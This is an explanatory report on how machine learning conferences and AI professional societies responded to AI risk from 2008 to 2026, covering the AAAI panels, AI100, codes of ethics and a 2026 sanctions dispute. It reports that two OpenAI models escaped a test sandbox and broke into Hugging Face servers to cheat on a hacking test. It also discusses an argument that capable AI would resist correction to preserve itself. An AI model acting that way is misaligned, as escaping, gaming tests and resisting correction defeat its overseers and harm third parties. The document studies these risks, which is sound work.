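# How machine learning conferences and professional societies have responded to AI risk

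## What conferences and professional societies can do about AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has no single governing body. Researchers publish mainly through annual conferences, and many belong to professional societies that run conferences, publish journals and write codes of conduct. Since 2008 these bodies have responded to worries about AI by convening panels, writing principles, asking authors ethical questions and recruiting people to review papers for ethical problems. Their narrow powers limit what these measures can achieve.

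Concerns about AI fall into two broad groups. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, including through the loss of human control over AI systems. For example, a system might pursue a goal its operators never intended and keep them from shutting it down. Near-term ethics concerns are harms from AI systems already in use or close to it, such as unfair discrimination, loss of privacy, surveillance and misinformation. A standard example is software that screens job applicants and scores women lower. The two groups overlap, since an autonomous weapon might wrongly kill one person and a large enough fleet of them might threaten a state. Discussions of catastrophic risk often focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people on most intellectual tasks, and on superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human abilities.

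### The bodies and who runs them

Three conferences dominate machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. They are NeurIPS (short for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Papers at these conferences have the prestige that journal papers have in many other sciences. Publishing one can help a researcher get a doctorate, a job or a promotion, so the organisers can ask a lot of authors.

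A California-based foundation runs NeurIPS under a board of researchers. According to *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026), eight of the fifteen officers and members work for companies, including four at Google or Google DeepMind, and the other seven work for universities and research institutes. The board appoints a senior programme chair, who assembles the team that selects papers. The two general chairs also sit on the board. NeurIPS (2026) said that they chose the remaining volunteers from nominations and hundreds of applications, and that the board reviewed their choices before invitations went out. The conference's ethical rules bind authors, reviewers and organisers.

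The International Machine Learning Society runs ICML, and researchers elect part of its board. *ICML is changing its constitution*, a blog post about a revision of the society's bylaws, describes these at-large elections as the most important thing the revision preserved. Under the bylaws, anyone active in ICML in the previous six years may nominate and vote, according to election instructions on the website of ECCV, a computer vision conference. The board listed by ICML (2022) included both elected members and recent conference chairs. ICLR also has a board of researchers, and on paper its code of ethics applies to sponsors and attendees as well as to authors, reviewers and organisers.

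The other three bodies are societies whose members elect their leaders. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) specializes in AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) covers all of computing, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) covers engineering and also writes technical standards. Members must follow their society's codes, and anyone who submits a paper to its journals or conferences must follow its publication rules. Expulsion is the heaviest penalty ACM or IEEE can impose on a member.

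None of the six bodies licenses practitioners. A doctor who loses a licence must stop treating patients, but an engineer can build and sell AI systems without ever having joined ACM or published a paper.

### The instruments and their force

Some of what these bodies do works only by persuasion. AAAI's president can appoint a panel of researchers to study a question, as happened in 2008 and again before a 2025 report, but the panel's report gives only its own opinion and binds nobody. Researchers can sign a statement of principles, and a signatory who later ignores it faces embarrassment at most. ACM and IEEE also advise governments. A legislature may disregard this advice or turn it into law, which would apply to companies that no conference can reach.

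Conferences can penalize violations of their codes of ethics. NeurIPS (2026), in its handbook for authors and reviewers, reserves the right to reject work that violates its code, revoke a paper's published status, inform the offender's employer and share names with other conferences. ICLR describes its code as a set of principles rather than prescriptive rules, but also reserves the right to refuse work at any point. Many of the codes draw on one another. ICLR borrowed from ACM's code, and ICML adapted its guidelines from NeurIPS's. ECML PKDD, a European conference, drafted its code in February 2026 with ICLR's as inspiration. According to that code, *Ethics* (2026), AAAI adapted its own from ACM's. Counting the codes therefore overstates how many groups of researchers have thought the matter through independently.

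NeurIPS's code mostly covers near-term ethics concerns. NeurIPS asks authors to consider safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias. The entry on safety could cover some catastrophic risks, since it concerns whether people could use a technology to injure or kill, and NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. No entry deals with people losing control of an AI system.

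ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work, but risks from general-purpose methods in unforeseeable or speculative uses "need not be addressed comprehensively". This exemption is understandable, since the inventor of a faster training algorithm cannot list everything that others will train with it. But many catastrophic scenarios begin with general-purpose systems, so the exemption covers much of the research that bears on them. ICML reviewers can flag a paper under six headings, from discrimination to legal compliance, but none of them is catastrophic risk, so a reviewer with that concern would have to file it under inappropriate applications.

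Requirements on papers make authors address a question, but the answer does not have to satisfy anyone. NeurIPS makes every author complete a paper checklist on reproducibility, ethics and societal impact, and tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a ground for rejection. Reviewers may also flag a paper for ethics review, in which separately recruited reviewers comment but cannot reject the paper, though the programme chairs can in extreme cases. A society can also found a venue for the subject, as AAAI and ACM did in 2018 with their conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Such a venue does not restrain anyone, but it gives researchers who study the effects of AI a place to publish that employers recognise, which may draw more people to the work over the years.

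Conferences act most firmly to protect their own reviewing. The code breaches that ICLR (2024) reported, in a round of over 7,000 submissions, were plagiarism, dual submission and collusion between reviewers and authors. For 2027, ICLR has capped submissions at 20 papers per author and at one for newcomers. Organisers can see and control these matters, but they have much less control over the spread of research. NeurIPS lets authors post a paper online before and during review, and after a rejection they may make it public on the conference's own reviewing site, marked as rejected. Rejecting a paper on ethical grounds therefore denies its authors a publication but leaves the method available to anyone who wants it. Reviewers also never see work that a company doesn't submit.

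### The biologists' precedent

The 2009 meeting of AAAI's first panel and the 2017 meeting that produced the Asilomar AI Principles both took a 1975 meeting of biologists as their model. In the early 1970s biochemists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues everywhere to voluntarily hold off on the experiments that looked most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until scientists could assess the hazards. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with laboratory precautions that were stricter for experiments with a greater estimated hazard. For riskier work, researchers were also to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The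 participants kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines for the research it funded.

AI researchers lack several of the things that made this work. Bart Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years after the first AAAI panel, pointed out that the DNA experiments carried immediate risks to researchers and the public, and that physical containment dealt with much of that risk. He thought AI researchers could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, for instance, but that restricting the underlying techniques would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and automated driving and trading need autonomous systems. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems, such as constraints on behaviour that engineers can prove will hold. Few AI systems acted on their own outside a laboratory when Selman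 was writing, so his point about immediate risk is more dated than his point about containment. The biologists also had a major public funder that could attach conditions to its grants. In AI, a finished program is far easier to copy than a laboratory, and companies pay for much of the leading research themselves.

### The sanctions dispute of March 2026

A dispute over US sanctions, unrelated to AI risk, showed how quickly researchers can make a conference back down. On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS released its handbook for the year with a rule that tied submissions to US sanctions law. Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had previously barred only entities on the US Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list, which often targets militants and drug traffickers, and that the new policy would have barred any entity under US sanctions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference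 after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies affected.

Chinese societies responded within two days. According to the state newspaper Global Times, the China Computer Federation called on researchers on 25 March to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation followed on 26 March. On 27 March, the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend and announced that papers at NeurIPS 2026 would not count as representative work in its evaluations. Objections also came from outside China. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reported that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, had refused to review.

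NeurIPS apologised the same day and changed the text. It explained in a statement, still on its *2026 Conference* page, that the handbook had linked to a government search tool covering far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. Global Times quoted the original clause as naming only the narrower list. The two accounts are compatible if the clause named that list but the link led to the wider tool. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found in April that the fallout had persisted and that some Chinese scientists had turned down invitations to help oversee the reviewing.

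The episode shows one limit on a venue's authority, the law of the country where its legal entity is based. NeurIPS dropped the wider restrictions but still has to comply with US sanctions, wherever it holds the conference. IEEE had faced the same problem earlier. According to The Transmitter, the US Treasury in 2004 reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries.

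Conferences are also limited by their dependence on unpaid work and on recognition by outsiders. NeurIPS received more than 21,500 submissions in 2025, up from just under 9,500 in 2020, and it needs volunteers to review them. It also doesn't decide whether a Chinese university or society will credit a paper it accepts. A rule against some line of AI research would expose the conference to the same pressure if enough researchers thought it unjust. The comparison is imperfect because the sanctions rule excluded people based on where they worked, while a rule about dangerous research would be based on what they had done.

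### Main moves, 2008 to 2026

| Date | Body | Move | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | AAAI | Convenes a presidential panel on long-term AI futures | Nobody |
| December 2016 | IEEE | Publishes the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*, with a chapter on superintelligence | Nobody |
| January 2017 | Future of Life Institute (a non-profit, not a society) | Hosts the meeting that produces the Asilomar AI Principles | Signatories, by choice |
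| February 2018 | AAAI and ACM | Hold the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society | Its authors |
| 2018 | ACM | Adopts a revised code of ethics | Members |
| March 2019 | IEEE | Publishes the first full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* | Nobody |
| 2020 | NeurIPS | Requires broader impact statements, in which authors describe the effects of their work on society, and begins ethics review | Authors |
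| August 2020 | ICLR | Completes the latest review of its code of ethics | All contributors |
| 2021 | NeurIPS | Replaces the required statement with the paper checklist | Authors |
| March 2025 | AAAI | Publishes its panel's report on the future of AI research | Nobody |
| March 2026 | NeurIPS | Announces wider sanctions limits on submissions and withdraws them within days | Authors and reviewers |

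These moves leave different kinds of evidence. A panel's report records what its members agreed to publish, which may depend largely on who was chosen. Principles and codes show what wording negotiators could agree on, but not how strongly anyone held the views or whether anyone acted on them. Impact statements show which effects authors mention when a conference requires them to write something, and these may differ from the effects that worry them. Ethics review records come closest to showing decisions, but NeurIPS publishes reviews only for accepted papers, unless a rejected paper's authors choose to disclose theirs, so rejections, the harshest decisions, are the hardest to find. A venue's publications reflect both what people submitted and what reviewers favoured. Experiments can test whether a code or a prompt changes behaviour, though usually in a small and artificial setting. Surveys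 can reach researchers who never sat on a panel, but the results depend on who replies.

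## The AAAI panel of 2008–09 on long-term AI futures

AAAI's first presidential panel on the future of AI left little documentation. In August 2009 its two chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published an interim report of a few pages, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). They reported that most of the panel doubted AI would escape human control on a large scale, and that the group assigned to the question wanted researchers to tell the public so. The panel also favoured research on keeping complex systems predictable.

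### Why AAAI commissioned the study

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, commissioned the panel in 2008 as president of AAAI. He wanted to answer worries that came mostly from outside the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed that a smart enough machine could design a smarter one, which could do the same in turn, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, later popularised the idea that such machines would end the human era, an event he called the Singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented it as good news. Horvitz told The New York Times, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that computer scientists would have had to make some kind of statement sooner or later, given how loud these voices had become. He compared the hopes of some technologists to the Rapture, the Christian belief that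 God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

AAAI asked the panel to consider when and how AI might succeed, including the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence. It also asked the panel to respond to concerns about the loss of human control, and to consider whether the field needed research guidelines, or policies to constrain autonomous systems. These terms of reference are still on AAAI's website.

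Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members, including the chairs, were mostly senior AI researchers, among them Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They worked in three groups. David McAllester's group covered the pace of progress, the control of AI and the long-term possibilities. Milind Tambe's group covered the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz's group covered ethical and legal questions.

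After several months of email and telephone calls, the panel met in private in late February 2009 at Asilomar, the site of the biologists' 1975 meeting. AAAI's photograph of the attendees shows 19 of the 25 members. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they had chosen the place partly for its symbolism. They limited the comparison, however, because the biologists' techniques had been advancing fast, while AI had progressed gradually, at a pace its own researchers often called disappointing.

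### What the panel concluded about losing control

Horvitz and Selman did not attribute every finding to the whole panel. The table lists what they wrote about catastrophic risk, whose view they said it was, and the reason they gave.

| Claim | Whose view | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| The public, novelists and futurists dwell on radical outcomes and overlook nearer ones | The group on control | Examples from fiction and from Kurzweil's writings |
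| An intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control are all doubtful | The panel "overall" | None |
| Researchers should develop better ways to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems | "A shared sense" | Fewer unexpected outcomes |
| Researchers should define an intelligence explosion more precisely and distinguish its possible forms | "Some panelists" | A better understanding of its likelihood and risks |
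| Researchers should explain to outsiders that radical outcomes are unlikely | The group on control | People would learn what AI can do for them and attend to shorter-term problems |

The panel argued briefly for its research proposals. Verifying a system means checking, ideally by mathematical proof, that its behaviour will stay within set limits. Researchers who think catastrophe unlikely can still want this, because a program that behaves unexpectedly can do a lot of damage without threatening humanity. The report records the members' scepticism but gives no argument for it. According to the chairs, members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the report does not specify which of its arguments they rejected or why.

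One reply to Good is that each improvement to a machine might be harder to find than the last, so that progress levels off even when machines do the research. If the difficulty grows quickly enough, an intelligence explosion may never happen. Another reply is that nobody in 2009 knew how to build a machine that could do AI research at all, but this ignorance only postpones an explosion. It is unclear from the interim report whether the panel members had either reply in mind.

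Horvitz and Selman's remark about disappointing progress comes closest to a reason, although they made it to explain why 2009 was unlike 1975. Decades of slow progress are some evidence against a sudden leap in the next few years, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once machines could improve themselves, because on Good's argument progress would then no longer depend on human researchers.

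The chairs also did not specify a period or a probability for "low likelihood." The phrase could have meant unlikely before 2030 or unlikely ever, and a chance of one in ten or one in a million. A one-in-ten chance of an outcome that might threaten everyone would justify a very large research effort, but a one-in-a-million chance might not.

Two of the recommendations are also in tension. Some members thought the intelligence explosion needed a better definition before anyone could properly judge its likelihood, while the group on control wanted to tell the public that it was unlikely. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can doubt that something vague will happen soon. But the group also proposed to share the rationale for scientists' comfort, which the report does not contain.

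Panel members disagreed more than the word "overall" suggests. In *The Singularity*, a post on a computational complexity blog, Lance (2009) recounted a conversation with McAllester, who chaired the group on control. McAllester would not commit to a date, but he thought the Singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, and that a computer would later improve itself repeatedly in a chain reaction, as in Good's intelligence explosion. McAllester may have been in the minority in his group, or the group may have been sceptical mainly about the timing or the danger. Lance disagreed with him altogether, arguing that human thought goes beyond anything a machine can do.

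### Nearer harms

The interim report lists Tambe's group under shorter-term challenges. The group recommended more research on using AI to protect privacy. It also wanted systems that can pass control smoothly back and forth between machine and person, and that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. The chairs gave no forecast of when disruptive advances might arrive.

The panel's most specific warning was that criminals might in future use viruses and worms that learn about particular people or organisations over a long time and then secretly act against them. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but the panel wanted research on security, cryptography and intrusion detection to begin before there was any evidence of one.

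The panel had no example of either AI-driven crime or large-scale loss of control, yet it advised vigilance about the first and proposed reassuring the public about the second. Part of the difference is defensible, because criminals were already writing malware and had an obvious motive to improve it, while no machine was close to redesigning itself. Still, the panel could have recommended research on verification without also proposing to tell the public that loss of control was a remote danger.

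Waltz's group asked who should be liable when an autonomous system does something harmful that nobody foresaw, for instance when choosing a medical treatment or a military target. It also considered machines that display feelings they do not have. Horvitz had recently demonstrated a program of this kind, which questioned patients about their symptoms and expressed sympathy. The group recommended more research on such questions, involving ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars. The interim report contains no proposal to restrict any line of AI research and no guidelines of the kind AAAI had asked the panel to consider.

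### How people received it

The panel presented its work before the report came out. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), a programme page for that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, lists a one-hour session in Pasadena on 15 July. Horvitz and Selman moderated and six members spoke, including Tambe and Waltz. McAllester, who chaired the group on control, was the only group chair not listed as a speaker.

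Ten days later The New York Times published a more alarming account. It opened with scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control, and it reported Horvitz's suggestion that some work might take place in a high-security laboratory. According to the article, the researchers agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would, whereas the interim report said that machines "might one-day" choose targets for weapons. But the newspaper also reported that the researchers generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences. AAAI's press coverage page, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, lists a New Scientist article from two days later under the headline "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?" The group on control had hoped to draw attention away from such questions.

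The New York Times article also helps explain why the group cared so much about public opinion. Paul Berg, the organiser of the 1975 meeting, told the newspaper that scientists should talk to the public before opposition hardens, as it had over genetically modified food. Mitchell, who had arrived thinking Kurzweil's predictions were far off, said the panel's meeting had made him want to be more outspoken. Afterwards he singled out the amount of data that companies and others were collecting about people's lives.

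At least one reader outside the profession complained on an online forum of finding nothing from the panel that justified its position. This was a fair criticism of the interim report, and no fuller account followed soon. When a book on the singularity reprinted the report three years later as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), it still included a statement that the final report had not appeared.

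The book's editors printed two replies. Itamar Arel thought the panel's view reflected researchers' disappointment that a long-awaited breakthrough had not come. He argued that one might come fairly soon, and named deep machine learning, which passes data through many layers of processing, as a promising result of recent brain research. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was possible and to ask how long people would have to control its development. He warned that dismissing such scenarios could be a historic mistake. Vinge was much friendlier to the panel and agreed that collaboration between people and machines was important. He thought the most important steps toward a good outcome were building better tools for that collaboration and continuing the discussion. He didn't think anyone needed to sound the alarm, because more and more people would join the effort, mostly for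 happy reasons.

### Selman's account of the change of view

The subject had returned to the main AI conference by 2013. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) described a 90-minute session on what would happen if AI succeeded, chaired by Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Thrun, from the 2008–09 panel, spoke alongside Henry Kautz, a recent president of AAAI, and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied catastrophic risks. Bryson, who also spoke, remembered the discussion as intense but cordial.

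In his slides, Selman described a wider shift over the roughly five years since the panel. He recalled that the members had thought AI needed careful study but saw no great urgency, and had found the warnings from outside the field alarmist. This is milder than the interim report he and Horvitz wrote in 2009, which called the radical outcomes themselves unlikely. A researcher can think a danger quite likely and still see no urgency because it is decades away.

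Selman now saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to machines starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on programs that reason and plan, assuming that another component would supply information about the program's surroundings. No such component worked well. Selman said that even Stanley, the self-driving car that Stanford entered in a desert race in 2005, had driven "blind". With working perception, engineers could start to use the reasoning and planning methods in the real world.

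Selman attributed much of this to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to succeed. The field had not predicted their success, and many researchers had given up on neural networks. He also pointed to commercial investment on a scale new to AI. He still counted common sense and the deeper meaning of language among the unsolved problems, and he saw no consensus about what to do. He raised the idea of having a separate AI module monitor a running system.

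The slides are one informed person's impression, with no count of how many colleagues had changed their minds. The reasons Selman lists are all about the pace of progress, and none is a new argument about whether people could control a superintelligence. If faster progress was enough to unsettle researchers, then slow progress had probably been a large part of what reassured them in 2009. This fits both the chairs' remark about a disappointing field and Arel's diagnosis.

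### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz (2014) wrote in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that a single study could not easily deal with many of the questions the AAAI panel had discussed. He proposed that Stanford University recruit a new study panel every five years for a century, and Stanford accepted in 2014. The project is known as AI100.

Horvitz's memo listed 18 topics, including loss of control of AI systems. The panel had doubted such outcomes, but Horvitz now asked whether they were possible, how they might come about and what research could make them less likely. He also thought people's anxieties needed an answer even if unwarranted, and worried that premature fear might slow or shut down valuable research. He thought missed opportunities, such as hospitals' slow adoption of AI, would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised.

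AI100's first study panel, 17 people led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, produced *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). The report covered only a typical North American city up to 2030 and left out military uses. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind and, unlike the 2009 panel, gave a reason. Nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, and the panel did not expect anyone to do so in the near future. Later events can test that prediction because it has a rough date. The panel also wrote that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible, a much stronger claim that the state of AI in 2016 could not establish.

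Stone, Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Tambe sat on both panels. Four of the seven members of the standing committee that set the 2016 panel's task, including Horvitz, had also served on the 2008–09 panel. The panels' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

The 2021 report gave more weight to harms already under way. *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI’s promises and perils*, a summary from Stanford HAI, which administers the project, emphasised everyday applications of AI and the ways people were abusing it.

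The third report came out on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026) introduced it that day in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* and listed 12 takeaways, one of which is that AI risks once seen as "pure science fiction" are now emerging. In 2009 the panel had traced fears of losing control largely to novels and films. Sheila McIlraith, who chaired AI100's standing committee in 2026, had been a member of that panel.

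Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) described some of the cases in the report. In July 2026, two models from the AI company OpenAI left the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. Nobody had told them to do this; they were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. The 2009 panel had foreseen AI that carries out stealthy attacks on computers, but it had imagined people, organisations or hostile governments directing them. The break-in was a loss of control, but not on the large scale that the panel doubted, and it was far from an intelligence explosion. The panel's concern about machines that simulate feelings has held up better, and the 2026 report warns about toys and chatbots that feign affection for children.

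According to Infobae, the 2026 report admits that the 2021 panel did not foresee ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), which announces a talk by the study's chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, asks why insiders underestimated how far they could get by scaling up the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Selman had made a similar point about deep learning a decade earlier. AI researchers had twice failed to anticipate a major advance in their own field, which weakens any reassurance based mainly on their sense of how fast it is moving.

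The 2009 interim report is good evidence of what two senior researchers felt able to publish on behalf of a panel that one of them had convened. It shows that prominent members of the profession could together endorse work on verification while most of them doubted that machines would escape control. Readers cannot infer from it how AI researchers as a whole were divided, because the panel was small and invited, the warnings had come mostly from people outside the field, and the chairs published no vote or dissent. McAllester's expectation of a self-improving machine, for example, is known only because he talked to a blogger.

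## The AAAI panel of 2025 on the future of AI research

AAAI published the report of a second presidential panel in March 2025, more than fifteen years after the first panel's interim report. Its chapter on ethics and safety set out an argument that people could lose control of AI, an outcome the first panel had mostly doubted. Journalists paid more attention to a survey published with the report, in which most respondents doubted that enlarging current AI systems would produce AGI.

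### How the panel worked

Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who was AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, chose 24 experienced AI researchers to join her on the panel. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly through monthly calls, and met in person for one day in January. Their subject was much broader than that of the 2008–09 panel, which AAAI had asked about long-term futures. The report (AAAI, 2025) has 17 chapters on topics including reasoning, hardware, sustainability and geopolitics. Each chapter covers its topic's history, current work and open problems, and ends with a page of survey results. This keeps the panel's opinions mostly separate from those of other researchers. A notice at the front attributes the findings to the panel members and not to their employers.

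The panel had little direct representation from the companies that build the most capable models. Most of its 25 members worked at universities, and the rest included researchers from IBM, Microsoft and Sony. No member listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta as an employer, though two Google researchers were among the 15 outside specialists who each contributed to one chapter.

The survey was open to the whole AAAI community, and 475 people responded. About 20% were students. Most respondents (67%) were mainly affiliated with academia, and 19% with corporate research. North America accounted for 53%, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%. Rossi's introduction doesn't give the number of people AAAI invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate from it.

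Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about, so each chapter's results come from a smaller group. Slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31%, or about 147, answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). The chapter on ethics and safety gives no such figure, but about a third of the sample probably answered its questions. Two of its percentages, 58.75% and 49.38%, match 94 and 79 people out of 160, and no smaller total fits both. The chapter's other percentages fit a total of 160 or 159. In his chapter on embodied AI, Alan Mackworth warns that its respondents selected themselves. The same caution applies to ethics and safety, since people who choose to answer questions on that subject probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

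### The chapter on ethics and safety

Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of Berkeley chaired this chapter. Neither had been on the 2008–09 panel. Rossi wrote that all the members discussed the report's content and contributed to various chapters, so Conitzer and Russell may not have written all of this one.

Conitzer and Russell object to the common view that "AI ethics" researchers study present harms such as discrimination while "AI safety" researchers worry about AI wiping out humanity. They point out that a self-driving car that runs over pedestrians is already a safety problem, and that it would be morally wrong to build AI with a significant chance of wiping out humanity. They add that recommendation systems that gradually lead users to believe conspiracy theories raise both ethical and safety concerns.

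They trace the division to the history of the field. AI researchers had promised too much several times and then gone through "winters" of disappointment and scepticism. Many learned to avoid speculating about the future, and some machine learning researchers even avoided the words "artificial intelligence". Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did the speculating instead. People worried about present harms found somewhat more support among academic AI researchers, which led to the AI, Ethics, and Society conference and another on fairness, accountability and transparency. This history may also help explain the first panel's attitude, since its members had spent their careers in a field that distrusted bold predictions, although calling radical outcomes unlikely was also a prediction.

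The chapter's argument for loss of control has three parts:

- People find it hard to specify an objective correctly. Conitzer and Russell call this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.
- A highly capable AI system is therefore very likely to pursue an objective that differs from what people want.
- Almost any objective gives a system reasons to protect itself and to acquire resources, since it cannot finish a task once someone has switched it off. A system more capable than people could keep them from correcting it.

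Conitzer and Russell present this partly as the reasoning of one community of researchers. But they themselves describe loss of control as "the obvious consequence" of making machines more capable than humans, and they quote Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control.

The argument is clearer than anything in the 2009 interim report, but two of its steps need more support. Conitzer and Russell call self-preservation and acquiring resources logical necessities for almost any objective, but a system might gain little from either if its task is short or its objective includes obeying an order to stop. Whether a badly specified objective becomes dangerous also depends on how engineers build the system. Developers don't give today's language models one fixed formula for everything they should want. Conitzer and Russell describe a method in which developers guide a model with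 English sentences, such as telling it to answer as a peaceful and wise person like Gandhi might. Plain English reduces the Midas problem by making a complicated wish easier to express, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will act on the wish in unfamiliar situations, and Conitzer and Russell call current methods of this kind extremely brittle.

The chairs' main claim is that near-term and long-term risks are becoming more connected. They point out that research on keeping an AI system's behaviour in line with people's wishes, once thought futuristic, now applies to products in daily use, and that greater capability has made older problems worse. Scammers can change their faces automatically during a video call with a victim, and people use realistic fake images for disinformation and revenge pornography. The chairs write that autonomous weapons "have arrived in force". They also describe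 an experiment in which researchers reversed the objective of a system meant to avoid toxic molecules, and it generated highly toxic ones. In another of their examples, a man used ChatGPT to help plan an attack in which he blew up a Cybertruck.

These examples show that the same technology can cause harms of very different sizes, but not that one remedy would work for all of them. Stricter identity checks might stop a romance scam but would do nothing about a system that resists correction. Conitzer and Russell leave open how many of the problems a single methodology could address. It is easier to argue that researchers concerned about immediate harms and those concerned about future ones should cooperate, because cooperation requires only some shared interests. The two groups had long campaigned together against lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025 the new International Association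 for Safe and Ethical AI, founded for researchers of both kinds, held its first conference, with 700 people attending in person.

The chapter also notes that some researchers who study present harms suspect companies of talking about extreme outcomes to make their products seem important and to distract people from damage the companies are already doing. Conitzer and Russell doubt that a company benefits from a story in which its technology ends humanity. But they concede that a belief in inevitability might prevent any effective response, and that immediate harms deserve attention.

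Conitzer and Russell open the chapter by calling for collaboration across disciplines, continuous oversight and clearer responsibility in AI development. Most of the rest is a list of questions, including whether universities need much larger computing budgets to study the leading models, what early warning signs might show that AI systems were escaping human control, and who is responsible when different groups have supplied a system's components. Several questions concern the profession's own procedures. University ethics boards, which review experiments on people, have rarely looked at AI research, and Conitzer and Russell ask whether that is appropriate. For example, they ask whether someone should review training on the whole web, or systems aimed at children. They also ask whether conferences should train reviewers to assess authors' impact statements consistently. They don't propose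 a limit on any kind of AI research.

### What respondents said about ethics and safety

Respondents' most pressing ethical concerns were near-term. Misinformation came first at 75% (about 120 people), followed by privacy at 58.75% and responsibility at 49.38%. The chapter gives no figure for loss of control, so the reported survey results neither support nor contradict its long argument on that subject, which rests on the chairs' reasoning.

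Majorities of respondents chose education (74.38%), technical research (71.88%) and regulation (60.62%) as ways to make AI safer, and 85.5% thought multidisciplinary approaches were important. A smaller majority of 55.63%, or 89 people, wanted the groups concerned with short-term and long-term problems to coordinate better. This was the survey's closest test of the chapter's main claim, and the support was modest given that respondents had chosen to answer questions on the subject. It also doesn't establish that the risks themselves are connected, because two groups can usefully coordinate over funding or conferences while studying unrelated problems. Joint conferences were the most popular way to bring researchers together, at 76.25%.

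The summary on the survey page describes a "growing consensus" for coordinated, well-funded efforts, but a single survey cannot show that a consensus is growing, and some of the written comments were sceptical. Some respondents found AI ethics too vague and too politically influenced to be effective. Others argued that regulation would fail because people already ignore existing standards. One teacher complained that students graduated and did the opposite of what the world needed. The summary also contrasts short-term ethical concerns with "long-term speculative research", although Conitzer and Russell had just argued that some of this research was no longer speculative.

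### The AGI chapter and its survey

Contributors to the chapter on AGI included Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal institute Mila, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* listed some abilities that the report found missing from current systems, including long-term planning, causal reasoning, continual learning (picking up new knowledge over time without retraining from scratch) and episodic memory (memory of particular past events).

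In the survey's best-known result, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. The question was only whether scaling would be enough, so someone who expects AGI soon from large models combined with a new method would also answer "unlikely".

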